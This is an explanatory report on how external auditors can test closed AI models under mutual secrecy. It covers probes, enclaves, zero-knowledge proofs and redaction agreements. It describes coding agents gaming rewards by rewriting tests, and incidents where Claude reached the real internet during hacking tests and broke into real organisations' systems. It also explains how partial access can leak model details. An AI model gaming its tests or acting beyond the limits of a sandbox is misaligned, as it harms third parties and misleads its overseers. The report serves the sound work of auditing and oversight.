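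They call the combination a mutual privacy problem. Let P be what a party wants to hide and R what it needs from the other side, with M for the developer and E for the auditor. The problem is mutual when both of these sets contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M

For the coding agent, the developer's secrets might include activations and reward code. The auditor's secrets include the hidden tests, because the developer wants to monitor the auditor's queries to check that the auditor stays within the agreed limits, and doing so would reveal the tests.

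Hiding the tests from the developer can make an audit less effective. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behavior if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues prefer to give auditors more information about the model, and accept that auditors will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knows.

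### Attacks on auditors

An auditor that works with several developers holds secrets from all of them, which makes it worth attacking. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In one, in March 2026, someone stole a key to METR's account for public models from a server that a researcher had set up personally, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use models heavily. The developer had donated the credits, so METR also received no bill that could have revealed the theft.

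In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to deceive its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally left open a route to a database of unpublished data. The database should have held only results from public models, but it also contained some outputs from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR believes the attackers never found it and that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

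METR sorts company data into four categories, from published results to secrets such as training methods and internal incidents, and keeps the two most sensitive categories behind information barriers. In May, somebody put data on the wrong side of a barrier. METR has since hired a security lead, added spending alerts and separated its public services from its internal systems.

Apollo Research has obtained a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which covers whether an organization's security controls are suitably designed on a given date. It is working toward a Type II certificate, which also covers whether the controls work over a period of months, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*. Developers can reasonably ask auditors for certificates, but a breach at the auditor does less damage if the most sensitive material never leaves the developer's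 machines.

### Remote interfaces

A remote interface lets the auditor send instructions to the developer's servers, where the weights stay. An ordinary interface accepts a prompt and returns text, but an extended one could also let the auditor record the activations at a certain layer, add a steering direction while the model writes, or compute a gradient. The fullest version gives the auditor "de facto" white-box access, which allows everything except copying the weights.

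Few audits need access to all of a model's internals. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) say in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that steering and sparse autoencoders can work with access to particular layers, while tracing a computation through the whole network requires far more access. A developer could therefore give auditors access to one layer for a probe and withhold the rest.

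Even partial access can leak confidential details of a model. A typical language model scores the possible next tokens by multiplying its last activation, a list of d numbers, by a fixed table. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and d is 8,000, every full set of 100,000 scores is a mixture of the same 8,000 patterns. An auditor who collected 10,000 sets could count the independent patterns and learn d, which developers often keep secret. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients reveal more, and might in some cases let an attacker recover part of the weights.

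The developer can reduce this risk by returning fewer numbers and limiting how many queries the auditor makes. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest that software could detect extraction attempts, which need systematic queries, and that contracts could forbid them. None of this protects the auditor, because whoever runs the interface can read everything that passes through it. Some developers promise certain customers that they won't retain such data, but an auditor can't verify the promise. One proposed design would even require the developer to read and approve all the auditor's code.

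The technique works. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, lets researchers read and change the activations of large open-weight models on its servers. With closed models, the main obstacles are getting the developer's consent and finding the engineering time to connect such an interface to the developer's systems.

### Testing a probe on a closed model

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a probe can detect when the closed coding agent rewrites tests. The weights never have to leave the developer:

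1. The auditor sends 2,000 coding tasks through the interface. The developer's servers store the activations from one agreed layer.
2. The auditor inspects the final files and labels each run as gamed or honest.
3. The auditor submits code for training a probe, along with the labels for 1,000 runs. The developer runs the code on the stored activations.
4. The code sets the alarm threshold using some of the honest runs among those 1,000.
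5. The code scores the other 1,000 runs, and the interface returns one score for each. The auditor compares the scores with the labels.

If 200 of those last 1,000 runs were gamed and the probe flags 160 of them, its recall is 80%. If it also flags 8 of the 800 honest runs, its false positive rate is 1%.

Only the 1,000 scores leave the building, and they take up about 4 kilobytes. The stored activations stay inside. With 10,000 tokens per run and 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, they take up 160 megabytes per run, or 320 gigabytes in total. The probe should stay inside too, because its number of weights would reveal the size of the layer.

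METR and OpenAI did something similar with text in 2025, when OpenAI ran METR's classifier over o3's hidden reasoning. In both cases, the auditor has to trust the developer to run the code honestly, because a dishonest developer could label the runs itself and invent plausible scores. The developer would also keep the tasks and the probe and could train its next model against both, so the auditor should write new tasks for the next audit.

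Steering works through the same interface. The auditor submits a direction and a strength, and gets back only the text the model then writes. A natural language autoencoder would be harder to arrange. Training one requires modified copies of the whole model, so the developer would have to host the training.

### Working on the developer's premises

An on-site auditor can examine material that the developer would never send over a network, and can watch the developer's staff run the code. Charnock and colleagues collect precautions from other industries. The company gives auditors accounts that expire automatically, limits each person to the files the task requires, and logs what they open. For the most sensitive documents, it can provide a reading room and an escort.

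In early 2025, Tlaie and Farrell described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". By the end of 2026, outsiders had worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Transluce will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI supplies, and OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security risks and conflicts of interest.

Company devices keep documents from leaving, but auditors can still remember what they read. They also expose the auditor's methods more than a remote interface does, because the developer may be able to see notes and unfinished analysis as well as queries. An auditor could prepare the hidden tests elsewhere and bring them in only for the final run. On-site work takes up the time of the assessors, the developer's security staff, and the engineers who explain its systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one liaison to coordinate the evaluation,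 though the dismissal of METR's main contact at OpenAI shows the danger of relying on a single person.

### Isolated test environments

An isolated environment is a computer or network with no route to the outside. It keeps the developer's model and the auditor's tests from leaking, and during hacking tests it should also stop the model from attacking real systems. It is less convenient for the auditor, who must go through a checkpoint to fetch a missing tool or send results out.

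Isolation has failed in practice. By late July 2026, Anthropic had found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Claude broke into real organizations' systems and treated them as part of the exercise. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the connection open. OpenAI reported that its models had also reached the public internet during hacking tests run by two outside partners.

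Only six of Anthropic's runs were involved, or about one in 23,500, but they did real damage. Each side apparently assumed the environment was closed. A contract should name the person who checks this, and that person should try to reach the internet from inside the environment before the model runs there.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can set aside a sealed region, called a secure enclave, whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. In an audit, the developer and the auditor would first agree on a program. The chip loads it and signs a statement identifying the program that is running. Both sides check the signature before the developer sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted tests. The chip decrypts both inside the enclave, runs the program and releases only the output they agreed on.

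For the probe, the output could be just the recall and false positive rate. The auditor wouldn't see the activations, and the developer wouldn't see the tasks and couldn't invent the scores. This is the only arrangement here that addresses both halves of the mutual privacy problem.

The developer still needs to read the agreed program carefully, because a dishonest auditor could hide an instruction to copy weights into the output. A small output, such as two percentages, limits the damage because it can hold very little of the model. If the auditor wants to keep the method secret as well as the tests, the developer has to approve a program it can't fully inspect. Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in earlier enclaves.

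Speed is less of a problem than it used to be. In 2024, Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured how much the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slows down language models. The slowdown was below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for larger models. They measured ordinary use, and a program that stores and analyzes activations could slow down more.

In 2024, Trask and colleagues built a proof of concept for AI evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues note that it could run only benchmarks and that the evaluator could see the model's architecture but not its weights. Charnock and colleagues report that all parties had to be online at the same time. Nobody appears to have published an audit of a leading closed model's activations in an enclave.

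### Proving which model the auditor tested

An audit is of little use to customers if the model they get is not the one that was audited. As a simple first step, Bucknall and colleagues propose that the developer give every version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. This prevents accidental mix-ups, but a dishonest developer could attach the same identifier to two different models.

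A cryptographic commitment is harder to cheat. The developer feeds the weights W and a random number r into a hash function H, which turns any data into a short string, and publishes the result c before the audit. Nobody can work out the weights from c, and the developer can't find other weights that produce the same string. After release, the developer has to show that the model answering customers matches c without revealing it. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For a prompt x and an answer y, the statement is:

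there exist W and r such that H(W, r) = c and f_W(x) = y

Here f_W is the computation the model performs with weights W. The checker normally has to know the computation's structure, so the model's architecture may leak.

These proofs take a long time to compute. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one inference by a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 proofs would take 250 hours of computing. Leading models are much larger, and a coding agent may take hundreds of steps on one task.

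Spot checks would reduce the work. If a developer secretly used another model for 5% of requests, an auditor who checked 60 requests at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching it. The developer would have to commit to its answers before learning which ones the auditor would check.

Models with the same weights can behave differently because the instructions and software around them also matter, as OpenAI found when it measured attacks on infrastructure. The proof should therefore also cover the model's standing instructions and filters. Bucknall and colleagues write that existing zero-knowledge audits let the developer see the whole audit, and they knew of no cryptographic method that would prove a developer isn't recording an auditor's queries. They also suggest a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. That requires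 no new mathematics, but developers would have to give up some control.

### Managed access in weapons inspections

Arms inspectors have faced a similar conflict. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets one member country demand a surprise "challenge" inspection of a site in another. The site may contain legitimate military or commercial secrets, so the treaty allows "managed access". The host can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. It can also ask inspectors to enter only a sample of buildings, which the inspectors choose. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

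AI audit rules could include that last duty. A developer that refuses to show its reward code could instead run the auditor's query and report how many rewarded attempts had edited a test file. However, the rules for challenge inspections are largely untested, because no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Inspectors have had far more practice with the convention's routine inspections of declared sites.

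The International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol of 1997 also allows managed access, to protect commercial secrets and information that could help someone build a bomb. Under the protocol, these restrictions must not prevent inspectors from obtaining credible assurance that a site has no undeclared nuclear material.

Nuclear scientists have also built something similar to the enclave. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the agency worked on a way to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing the weapons' design. Their "information barrier" measured a sealed container and showed only whether the contents passed. The host worried that the device might record secrets, while the inspectors worried that the host might have rigged it. The project produced working prototypes, but the three parties never put the system into routine use.

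A pass-or-fail device suits a question that both sides can state in advance, such as whether a container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium or whether a known probe detects test-rewriting. The device doesn't suit an auditor who is still looking for the loophole and needs to read transcripts and follow unexpected leads.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets outside researchers request confidential data from very large online platforms and search engines. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding and data security, then sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. For sensitive data, the regulator can require researchers to work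 in a secure environment instead of taking copies.

Applications for non-public data opened only in October 2025, after the Commission adopted the detailed rules. Enforcement began with public data, which was an easier matter. That same month, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Companies can evidently resist even modest access that the law requires, but a regulator can penalize them. An assessor at OpenAI who thinks a trade-secret objection is exaggerated has no regulator to appeal to.

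### Who may remove what

In 2025, developers often decided which findings the public could read after an audit by writing the summary themselves. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it includes outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

Anthropic tried a more open method that year. It wrote a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work, gave METR both the full and the redacted versions, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) addresses four questions:

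- What kinds of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Does METR accept Anthropic's public reasons?
- Do the redactions balance Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's?
- Do any of them affect METR's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic made fairly small cuts and marked where each one occurred. They covered its training methods, its filtering of training data, changes between model generations and the progress of its internal research. METR agreed that these details could aid misuse or help competitors.

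METR considered only two of the cuts material to its assessment: an estimate of how much more effective computing power went into training Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. At METR's suggestion, the public version states that Anthropic shared this information with METR, so readers know what kind of figure is missing and that an outsider took it into account. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, and published the questions but not the answers.

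METR used a different order for its report on four companies' internal models. It first wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. This order makes it easier to combine evidence from competitors, but an omission may leave no visible gap in the text, so readers depend more on METR to mention what is missing.

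The OpenAI agreements of November 2026 set more explicit limits.

| Evaluator | What OpenAI may ask to remove or keep unpublished | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but nothing simply because it is unfavorable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
| Transluce | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

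Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, improve on METR's contract for testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which let OpenAI block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. But their protection for unfavorable findings has a weakness, because nearly everything an assessor learns inside a company is confidential. OpenAI could object to a detail because it is embarrassing and cite only confidentiality. Apollo could then publish its conclusion without that evidence and explain how the omission affects it.

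Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo has independent proof. This rule could be more restrictive. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team knew for months that its reward code accepted rewritten tests. The code and training attempts might prove that the loophole existed, but not when the team learned of it. For that, Apollo would need internal Slack messages, which Von Arx told NPR no assessor can read.

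Some restriction is reasonable, since an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. The rule would be easier to defend if OpenAI had to answer by a deadline and give a reason for refusing.

### What a redaction statement covers

A redaction statement explains how much the removed material matters. In the one at the top of the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues say that the text mentions every important cut, so readers can concentrate on the marked gaps instead of wondering whether crucial facts are missing elsewhere.

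A good statement can also narrow down the missing fact. Suppose a developer redacts the percentage of rewarded training attempts that edited a test file. The auditors could write, "The developer removed a figure between 1% and 5%, and no value in that range would change our conclusion." This protects the exact number but still lets readers judge the argument, whereas "The developer removed a figure" would tell them almost nothing.

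A redaction statement doesn't cover evidence that the evaluators never received. In September 2026, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI about press reports that the company had dictated the terms of the Hugging Face investigation and limited the data to a single week. The letter also cited research suggesting that the agents' operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. Both concerns could be justified even if the redaction statement was true. Readers therefore also need to know what the evaluators asked for and didn't get.

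Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain such limits publicly, which it calls "meta-transparency". Less than three weeks after the pilot was announced, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterization. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The public learned of the dispute with most of the four-month pilot remaining, so OpenAI still had time to widen the access.
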